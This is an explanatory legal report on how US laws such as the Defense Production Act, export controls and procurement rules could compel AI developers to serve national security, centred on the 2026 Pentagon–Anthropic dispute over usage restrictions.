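# US Statutory Powers for Directing Private AI Work Toward National Security Ends

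## What the government can ask of an AI developer, and where its authority comes from

The United States has no single statute for directing a private AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI that trains the most capable AI models. Most of what these companies did for national security in 2026 was by agreement with the government. The government can also fall back on older laws on industrial mobilisation, atomic secrets, patents, exports and federal purchasing, and in 2026 officials used or threatened to use several of them when agreement failed. Lawyers are less sure what these laws require of an AI developer than of a steel mill, because Congress wrote them with other products in mind.

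### The partnership in late 2026

Defence contracts are the firmest part of the arrangement between the government and AI developers. In May 2026 the Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum. A contract binds both sides to little beyond its terms, so it matters how those terms treat the developer's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. OpenAI states that its contracts with the department prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In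 January, however, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had directed his department to put an any-lawful-use clause into all its AI contracts within 180 days, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the usage policy says.

*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military contracts after the company refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the dispute was still before the courts in November 2026. The June memorandum addresses the same worry about dependence on a supplier. President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an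 AI system that troops rely on. A memorandum of this kind directs agencies, and it binds a developer only when an agency writes the rule into a contract and the developer signs.

Testing agreements are less binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had earlier agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also announced pre-release evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

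President Trump added a second channel in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a status that the NSA's director assigns based on the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The administration finished the framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither side has to publish results or disclose that a review took place. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra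 model.

A developer can stay out of the framework without breaking any law. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but the disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises. Section 5 leaves intact every power that Congress has given an agency elsewhere. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models.

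Critics doubt that the process is voluntary. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that in its first two months it depended on government pressure and on developers' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That goes too far as a description of the law. The export-control order came before the framework existed, so it cannot have punished Anthropic for refusing to take part. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether any developer has declined a review or been punished for declining. Still, every company that considered an invitation in August had seen a rival lose its flagship products for nearly three weeks.

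The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has the least legal force. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI), promised four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and in use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories have since accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that they would hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place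 by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Promises of this kind can also gain legal force in other ways. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expect that voluntary commitments may over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was already investigating several AI companies, and it could argue that a developer was deceptive if it advertised a control it did not run. But nothing in the four layers entitles a defence official to a model, a document or a veto, and the auditor's reports go to the company's own board.

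### Seven demands

An official who wants more than a developer has agreed to may want any of seven things:

- *Supply us first.* The Department of Defense goes to the front of the queue for a model that the developer already sells.
- *Drop your terms of use.* Hegseth wanted Anthropic's model Claude without the ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- *Change the model or build a new one.* The Pentagon sought from OpenAI a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.
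- *Give us information.* President Biden required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests in Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.
- *Keep this secret.* An agency forbids a developer's researchers to publish a new training method.
- *Do not provide it to these people or countries.* The June 2026 order led Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, its own employees among them, as NDTV Profit reported in *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).
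- *Delay or stop a training run or a release.* OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Developers willingly meet several of these demands for money. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Department of Defense had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. OpenAI accepted the delay of GPT-5.6 but objected that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The law matters when a developer refuses a demand or needs to know what would happen if it refused.

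Whether an official can compel the developer depends on the demand. Rozenshtein makes this point about the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era statute that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. The government has well-established authority under the act to demand priority access to an existing product. An order to retrain the model would require the company to provide something it does not make, and the statute's text does not clearly cover that. The question for each power is therefore which of the seven demands the government can use it to enforce against a developer that refuses.

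The categories can overlap. On paper, the June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, yet both models went offline for users worldwide, so a restriction on who may have a model had the same effect as an order to withdraw it. A demand for the model weights is harder to categorize. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. An official could describe a demand for them as a purchase or as a request for information, and that description would determine which statute the official had to rely on. Biden's order required developers to report on their weights but not to hand them over.

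### Where an order gets its force

To give an order to a private company, a president needs authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952 when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives him no general power over domestic industry, so disputes over these orders are nearly always about whether a statute authorizes them.

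A president uses an executive order to instruct officials how to use powers they already have, and the order binds a company only where a statute authorizes it to. Executive Order 14434, also of 29 September 2026, directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and, as Arnold & Porter note, imposes no obligations on private parties. Biden's reporting rules did impose obligations, because he based them on the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act. Trump would likewise need a statute to make the voluntary review of models compulsory, and could not do so merely by deleting section 3(c).

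The president exercises few of these powers personally. Congress gives some to the president, who delegates them to departments by executive order, as a general law on delegation permits. It gives others directly to an official, such as the head of the patent office, who issues secrecy orders on inventions. The route matters in a dispute because officials can use only the powers that Congress or the president has given them. A department that writes regulations for a power must also follow them until it changes them, even where the statute would have allowed more. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, but the Commerce Department writes the rules for priority orders on most industrial goods. A secretary of defense who wants to use the act on a developer therefore works under Commerce's rules.

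### Limits that cut across the statutes

The Constitution can limit what the government does even when a statute authorizes it. A *prior restraint* is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, and US courts presume it unconstitutional. The government most clearly risks imposing one when it orders a developer's researchers to keep quiet. Whether the same rule protects the release of a model depends on whether a model counts as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely mainly on a 1990s case in which a researcher named Bernstein challenged licensing rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A federal district court treated his software as speech. As Mark and Scher read the case, the Ninth Circuit did not extend that treatment to object code,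 the version of a program that instructs a machine rather than a human reader, and the litigation ended without a binding precedent. Weights are closer to object code than to a scientific paper because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads.

Mark and Scher also expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for AI models if it has proper procedural safeguards. They think an order classifying AI research would face a much stricter test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If they are right, officials could block the release of a dangerous model more easily than the publication of research explaining how to build one.

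*Compensation for property taken* comes from the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated a company's trade secrets as property, so secret weights and unpublished training methods would probably qualify. If officials physically take something over, such as a hall full of chips, the duty to pay is close to automatic. If they only restrict what the owner may do with it, courts weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the character of the government's action, and owners often lose. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court declined to treat even a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, which weakens the case for compensating a developer whose release is delayed by three weeks. The usual remedy is money afterwards, which is little help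 to a developer that wants to keep its weights to itself.

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts require clear language from Congress before they accept an agency's claim to a power of great economic or political weight. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court applied it in early 2026, when it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The president had based them on a 1977 emergency law that refers to regulating imports but never mentions tariffs. An official who reads a general word like "services" to include the forced retraining of an AI model would invite the same objection.

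The comparison is limited because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act precisely so that presidents could direct parts of the economy. Rozenshtein accepts that the Act clearly allows some compulsion. In his view, the doctrine applies with more force the further a demand goes beyond priority access to existing products. Mark and Scher apply the doctrine to a larger demand, a standing system for licensing models or classifying AI research, and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

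### The five groups of powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950, under an extension that ran through September 2026, gave the president power to put defence orders ahead of other work, control the distribution of goods and services, and collect information from industry. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Classification law, including the Atomic Energy Act, governs when officials can treat information that a private company developed itself as secret. The Commerce Department can use export controls to require a licence before a developer releases technology to foreign countries or to foreign persons, including those inside the United States. Procurement law lets agencies set the terms of their purchases and, on certain findings, exclude a supplier as a security risk.

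## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the statute best suited to requiring a developer to supply the government first. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Two of the three remaining titles are Title III, which lets the president finance production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII, which contains definitions and miscellaneous powers.

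Title I of the Act allows two kinds of order that can override a company's commitments to its other customers. A priority order, usually called a *rated order*, moves a purchase ahead of the seller's other business. An *allocation order* controls how companies distribute or use materials, services or facilities, whether or not the government is buying anything.

### Who may place an order

The main provision of Title I is section 101, *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511). Subsection (a) lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of others when he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must find the company capable of the work, but does not have to declare an emergency or show a shortage. National defense is also a broad category. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014),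 a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure to the reasons for a rated order.

Congress exempted contracts of employment from priority orders. A developer may have to move staff onto a rated contract to fill it, but no official can use Title I to stop a researcher from resigning. This gap matters in the AI industry because a few people can be as hard to replace as the chips.

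Section 201 of Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, delegates the power by type of resource. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists the Department of Defense for water, Health and Human Services for health resources, and Commerce for all materials, services and facilities that no other department covers. The list does not name AI models or computing capacity, so both fall to Commerce.

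Section 202 of the executive order also requires a written determination that the programme behind a purchase is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The secretary of defense makes this determination for military programmes. Commerce has authorized the Department of Defense to put ratings on its own contracts. A Pentagon contracting officer can therefore send a developer a rated order without asking the White House, provided that the order follows Commerce's regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700).

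### What a rated order requires

The regulation has two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Most rated orders are DO. The secretary of defense or his deputy must approve a programme before its orders can carry the DX rating, which they reserve for the most urgent work.

An order counts as rated only if it has four elements:

- the rating itself, with a code for the programme it supports
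- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not enough)
- the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders
- a notice that the order is "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier must follow part 700.

The notice comes from section 700.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which Commerce last amended in July 2024. If an emergency preparedness order requires faster action, it must also state how quickly the supplier has to answer. In a dispute like the one between Hegseth and Anthropic, a secretary's letter demanding wider access to a model, without a rating or delivery date, would put pressure on the developer but would not oblige it to do anything under Title I.

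A company that receives a valid rated order must normally accept and fill it, whatever it has already promised to other customers. *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003), in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes this long-standing rule and also bans discriminating against rated orders, for example by charging more for them. Exceptions include orders for items the company does not supply and orders from buyers who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

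Under the regulation as BIS revised it in 2014, the supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. Commerce amended the regulation again in July 2024, so these periods may have changed. Emergency preparedness orders can set a shorter limit. If the supplier cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot cite conflicting orders from unrated customers as a reason, because the purpose of the rating is to give the rated order priority over them.

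A supplier must reschedule other work only as far as necessary to deliver a rated order on time. If it has spare capacity, it uses that first, without delaying other customers' orders. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier prioritizes the one with the earlier delivery date. If the delivery dates match, it prioritizes the one it received first.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer has 100 interchangeable units of computing capacity for March. Commercial customers have bought 85 of them under unrated orders, and 15 are idle. Every government order below is for delivery in March.

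The Department of Defense sends a DO order for 30 units. The developer commits its 15 idle units and takes another 15 from its commercial customers, who keep 70. A DX order for 20 units follows. DX outranks DO, but the DO customer loses nothing because the developer has to fill both orders and can do so by taking 20 more units from its commercial customers, who are left with 50.

A DX order's higher rating matters only after the developer has taken all the units allotted to its unrated customers. If a second DX order arrives for 60 units, the developer takes the last 50 from its commercial customers and the other 10 from the DO order.

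| Stage | DX orders | DO order | Commercial customers | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| After the DO order for 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| After the DX order for 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| After a further DX order for 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome also depends on which orders arrive first. If the developer had accepted DX orders for 80 units before the DO order arrived, it would have had to turn down the March date for the DO order, because 30 more units would have interfered with the DX work. It would then have offered the first later date on which it had capacity.

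The regulation does not rank unrated customers among themselves, so the developer in the example would choose which to cut, and it could protect its largest customer at the expense of small ones. The act protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract in order to comply with a rated order, so the displaced customers would mostly have to absorb the loss.

Priority orders fit AI awkwardly in two ways. First, developers use much of their computing capacity to train their own models, not to fill customers' orders. The regulation lets a supplier refuse some orders for items it has made only for its own use, so a developer could argue that it may refuse orders for its training cluster, but not for capacity it already rents out. Second, running a model does not use it up. If the Pentagon wants a copy of an existing model for its own classified servers, and the developer already sells copies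 on those terms, the developer can fill the order without making other customers wait. Priority is useful when the item ordered is scarce, and in AI the scarce items are usually chips, electricity and engineers' time.

### Ratings further down the supply chain

A company that receives a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill the contract, and its suppliers must do the same. The requirement extends down to component makers, which may have no other connection with the government.

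Priority orders could have a large effect on competition between developers. Suppose one hypothetical developer has a DO-rated contract to run its model for the Pentagon, and another has refused the Pentagon's terms. If both have ordered chips or transformers from the same supplier, and it cannot fill both orders on time, the developer with the rating gets its order first and the other waits. Similarly, a rated order to a cloud company for servers to run the cooperating developer's model could push the other developer out of capacity it was renting. In both cases, the uncooperative developer has received no order from the government, so it has nothing to refuse and would struggle to find an order to challenge in court.

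Under Part 700, the cooperating developer may use the rating only for what it needs to fill the rated contract, which excludes chips for its next commercial training run. A company also needs specific permission to use a rating for production or construction equipment, and chips in a data centre look more like production equipment than parts of a finished product. But the department that favours the developer would support its request. Chips that arrive early for a defence contract also free up older ones for commercial work, which weakens the restriction on commercial use.

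Subsection (c) of section 4511 provides a separate route for electrical equipment, allowing priority orders and allocation "to maximize domestic energy supplies". The president must first find that the materials, equipment or services are scarce, critical and essential to energy production, conservation or construction, and that the country could not reasonably meet the need without the order. A data centre uses energy rather than supplying it, so its servers would not qualify. The turbines of a new power station beside it might, so an official who wanted to help a particular developer could prioritise equipment for the station that powers its data centre.

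The sources on the 2026 disputes do not show officials using ratings in this way against a developer. But this use of Title I would be the easiest to defend in court, because each step is an ordinary purchase of an ordinary product.

### Allocation

Allocation is the stronger power, and the regulation provides three forms of it. A *set-aside* requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A *directive* requires it to take or stop a particular action, such as halting production of an item or diverting a facility to another purpose. An *allotment* limits how much of a material, service or facility anyone may use for a given purpose.

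Under the current eCFR text, every allocation order must describe the required action in detail, explain how the order ranks against DX, DO and unrated orders, and give calendar start and end dates. Officials therefore cannot use one to impose an open-ended freeze, though they could issue another when it expired.

On paper, the allocation power could support a demand that rated orders cannot. An allotment could cap the computing capacity that anyone may use for training runs, and a directive could divert a data centre from training to defence work. The policy rules in the regulations make allocation a last resort. The Department of Energy's version permits it only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defence, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It also bans rationing at the retail level and requires officials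 to spread the burden fairly, so that no supplier gives up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Commerce's regulation has a matching policy section. An allocation order that singled out one developer because of a dispute with the Pentagon would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

Presidents have hardly used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War. The main exception came during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump delegated authority over health supplies to the Department of Health and Human Services in March 2020, and in April the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued an allocation order that kept certain masks and gloves from leaving the country. That order was a temporary response to an acute shortage of physical goods. A cap on training runs would have no such precedent, and a developer could invoke the major questions doctrine against it with more confidence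 than an exporter of masks or gloves could against the 2020 order.

### The scarcity finding

Subsection (b) of section 4511 partly determines how freely the government can use Title I. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the subsection as a condition on all use of Title I. On that reading, the president could not place any rated order without finding that the material was scarce.

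The Defense Production Act requires two findings only when the president uses its priority and allocation powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". He must find that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". A rated order for 30 units from one developer does not control general distribution, so on the plain text the Pentagon can place it without any finding of scarcity.

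Other parts of the law support the narrow reading. Subsection (c), on energy, has its own scarcity finding, which Congress expressly applied to both priority orders and control over distribution, but it did not use the same words in subsection (b). Subsection (d) requires departments to write rules for using Title I "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions", which would be odd if every use depended on a severe shortage. The note on the 1953 amendment in the U.S. Code records that Congress kept the powers for defence production and generally ended them for the civilian market, except in special cases of shortage. Commerce's regulation, the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise places the section on the civilian market among the rules on allocation, well away from those on rated orders.

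Practice also supports this reading. The Department of Defense routinely rates contracts, and presidents do not issue a scarcity finding for each one. Trump did make the finding in his March 2020 order, for protective equipment, ventilators and other health resources, but that order gave the health secretary control over their distribution in the civilian market. The Research Service's description is probably a compressed summary, and a developer would take a considerable risk by basing its defence on it.

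A series of rated orders that absorbed most of the country's supply of advanced chips could still amount to controlling their general distribution, even though each order was an ordinary purchase. It is also unclear how the finding applies to services. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but did not change the word "material" in subsection (b), so an official could argue that she may ration rented computing capacity without a finding. The developer could fairly reply that the act defines materials to include products and the services ancillary to them, and that Trump's 2020 order treated civilian materials as "including applicable services".

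### A power that keeps expiring

Title I is temporary. Congress has put an expiry date on most of the act since 1950 and has extended it at least 53 times, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Extensions used to last for years, with those of 2014 and 2019 running for five and six years. When the 2019 extension expired on 30 September 2025, Congress had not passed a replacement, and Title I lapsed until November.

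Since then Congress has extended the act a few months at a time. The law that ended the lapse extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill, passed in December 2025, extended it to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August as part of a stopgap spending bill, extended it to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it on 2 September.

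Congress had not acted again by early December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, published at the end of the Thanksgiving recess, reported that another stopgap looked inevitable but had no agreed terms, and that the White House had suggested one running to 31 March. Rainey (2026) reported in *Jeffries Says Government Shutdown Can Be Avoided* that on 2 December the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, still described the remaining days as "an eternity" in congressional terms. The main obstacle was funding for the war in Iran, so the act's expiry date depends on an unrelated dispute. A new spending stopgap would extend Title I only if Congress included a provision doing so, as it did in September.

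Four sections have no expiry date:

- section 4514, which bars wage and price controls under the act unless Congress authorizes them
- section 4557, which protects companies from liability for complying with an order
- section 4558, on approved agreements between companies
- section 4565, on reviews of foreign investment.

Section 4511 is not among the provisions exempt from the Act's expiration date, so the government would have to stop issuing new rated orders under it if Congress did not extend the Act in time. The power to collect information from industry would also expire.

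Some authority would survive if Title I lapsed on 11 December. A 1975 law provides that the act's expiry does not affect the president's authority over energy supplies under subsection (c), so an official could still try to use it to give priority to equipment for a power station. Part 700 also rests on more than one statute. The September 2025 text of the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* cites a provision of the military draft law, 50 U.S.C. 3816, which lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials for the armed forces. That provision covers tanks and ammunition but is a poor basis for ordering a developer to provide an online service.

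The September stopgap also limits the use of Title I while the power remains in force, because a rated order is a purchase and the buyer needs money it may lawfully spend. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that the stopgap keeps the Department of Defense at the previous year's funding levels, and that programmes due to begin in the 2027 fiscal year generally cannot start under it. The department can put a rating on work under an existing AI programme, but for a new one it would probably have to wait for a full-year budget.

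### H.R. 7688 and the defence bill

The most developed proposal for a longer extension is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41-0 on 15 April to send it to the full House. The bill would renew the act until 30 September 2031 and add conditions to Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president could invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main disaster relief law), or a public health emergency. If that is right, the bill would end the routine use of rated orders in peacetime and give a developer a strong new defence.

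As reported by the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would require an emergency only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It lists the three kinds of emergency in subsection (b), directly after the scarcity finding, so they fall under that subsection's opening words about such distribution. A president who wanted to ration chips among civilian buyers would need both a scarcity finding and an emergency, but a contracting officer could still send a developer a DO order without either. The bill also keeps the requirement for rules that cover "nonemergency conditions", which would have little purpose if Title I applied only in emergencies. A court that gave more weight to the committee's aims than to its wording might still side with the Research Service, and Congress could settle the matter by moving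 the emergencies into subsection (a).

Even on the broader reading, the condition might not restrain a president for long. Dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time, some decades old, and a president can declare another by proclamation. The president would still have to show that the order addressed that emergency, and an order to give the Pentagon better terms for using a chatbot might not meet that requirement.

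Some of the bill's smaller changes to Title I would matter more to developers. It would strike the words "or appropriate" from subsection (a), so that the president would have to deem an order necessary. It would limit any control over civilian distribution to one year, extendable by up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. Another clause would help the government by letting departments waive or revise their own regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies" under Title I. If AI models fall within the bill's definition of that term, Commerce could set aside the deadlines and grounds for refusal in part 700, which are a developer's main protection against an unwanted order.

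H.R. 7688 had no companion bill in the Senate as of 13 August. Its best chance of becoming law is through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House passed its version of that act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after adding a renewal of the Defense Production Act through 2031, as Defense Daily reported in *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. A June amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) has the same limits on civilian distribution as H.R. 7688, so the renewal may also include the bill's other changes to Title I.

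The Senate has not taken up its own version since 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Staff of the two armed services committees have been informally negotiating a compromise. The defence bill was still pending on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). That bill and H.R. 7688 will both expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. If they expire, Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November, would decide whether to start again.

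## Whether a Defense Production Act order can change a model or its terms of use

A rated order under the Defense Production Act puts a purchase of a developer's existing product ahead of other orders. In February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act more broadly, to obtain Anthropic's model Claude on terms the company had refused. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act would have allowed it. The legal answer depends on whether an official wants the same model sooner, the same model without its usage policy, or a model the developer has retrained.

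### The February ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of Defense was discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing any lawful use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling in the lawsuit that followed. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

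Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The legal publication Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by then.

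No official appears to have issued an order of this kind to an AI developer since. The August ruling mentions the act only as something Hegseth had proposed using. When the White House restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, it relied on export control law, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. AI developers may still have received ordinary rated orders. The Department of Defense rates about 300,000 contracts a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) by James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge. A rating on an AI contract that the developer was glad to fill would not necessarily become public.

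It was never clear what Hegseth would have ordered. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) quoted an Axios report that he would force Anthropic to "tailor its model to the military's needs", which suggests a new model. In his statement on 27 February, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, which sounds more like the existing model on new terms.

The difference matters because Anthropic limits Claude in several ways, according to the district court. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and customers agree to a usage policy. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene while the model is in use. An order to switch off these safeguards would be less contentious than an order to change the training or the usage policy, because Claude Gov, the version for national security users, already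 runs without safeguards that can intervene.

### The same model, sooner

The government's legal position is strongest when it asks only for speed. Rozenshtein notes that officials regularly use priority orders to buy software and IT services, and an order for more Claude capacity in a crisis would be similar.

A developer with no government contract has a slightly better argument. The statute gives priority to "performance under contracts or orders", and Baker points out that "under" may imply a contract that already exists. But the same sentence lets the president "require acceptance" of orders by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Baker thinks the text supports either reading. The government's reading seems stronger, because the power to require acceptance would add little if it applied only to companies that had already signed contracts. Commerce's mandatory acceptance rule also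 supports the government's reading.

Faster delivery would not have helped Hegseth much, because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and his department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. A rated order on Anthropic's usual terms would have given him the same model with the same two restrictions.

### The same model without the usage policy

The government would first argue that this demand leaves the product unchanged. The district court accepted that the usage policy for defence work is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The company cannot see how the department uses Claude. Without the policy, Claude would have the same weights and answer prompts in the same way, so Hegseth could say that the dispute was only about the terms of sale.

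Rozenshtein expects Anthropic to answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells. It does not offer Claude to anyone without them, so on this view the government would be demanding a new product. That argument is harder to maintain because Anthropic told the court that it could not control deployed models and so could not sabotage them. In a dispute over the Defense Production Act, the same evidence would suggest that the usage policy is separate from the model.

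Anthropic would not have to win that argument to refuse a rated order. Section 700.13(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a supplier reject a rated order in several situations, and two of them matter here:

- the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment"
- the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

The supplier must not discriminate among customers when it relies on either ground. Rozenshtein cited both as current in February 2026.

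The ground on terms of sale suits Anthropic well. The government could object that the company negotiates its terms with each customer, so none of them are "regularly established". By January 2026 the department's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But the district court found that the department's policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and these are the two terms Anthropic would be defending.

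Other developers may not have this defence. A company that has sold its model to the Pentagon under an any-lawful-use clause will struggle to describe a later restriction as a regular term. The regulation also forbids suppliers from imposing different terms on rated orders than on comparable unrated ones. A developer that accepts the clause in one contract therefore has less legal protection in the next.

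Both grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Hegseth would need the commerce secretary to remove them. That is a modest obstacle when both serve the same president. But Commerce cannot give the president more power than Congress did. The statute lets him require a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A developer's best textual argument against a rated order of this kind is probably that this phrase covers when it performs a contract, not what the contract allows, because dropping a usage policy would not get the Pentagon's order filled any sooner.

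The government would then turn to the allocation power, which is worded much more loosely. It lets the president distribute what companies supply "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires. An official could argue that "upon such conditions" covers the terms on which a developer supplies its model. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favours the government. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had earlier studied how the act applies to AI, as saying neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

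Commerce's rules for allocation orders are also stricter on the supplier. As of June 2026, *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* (eCFR, 2026) requires a company to accept and comply with every such order. It has no exception for orders that don't meet the company's terms or that cover items it doesn't supply. A company that cannot comply fully must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can in the meantime.

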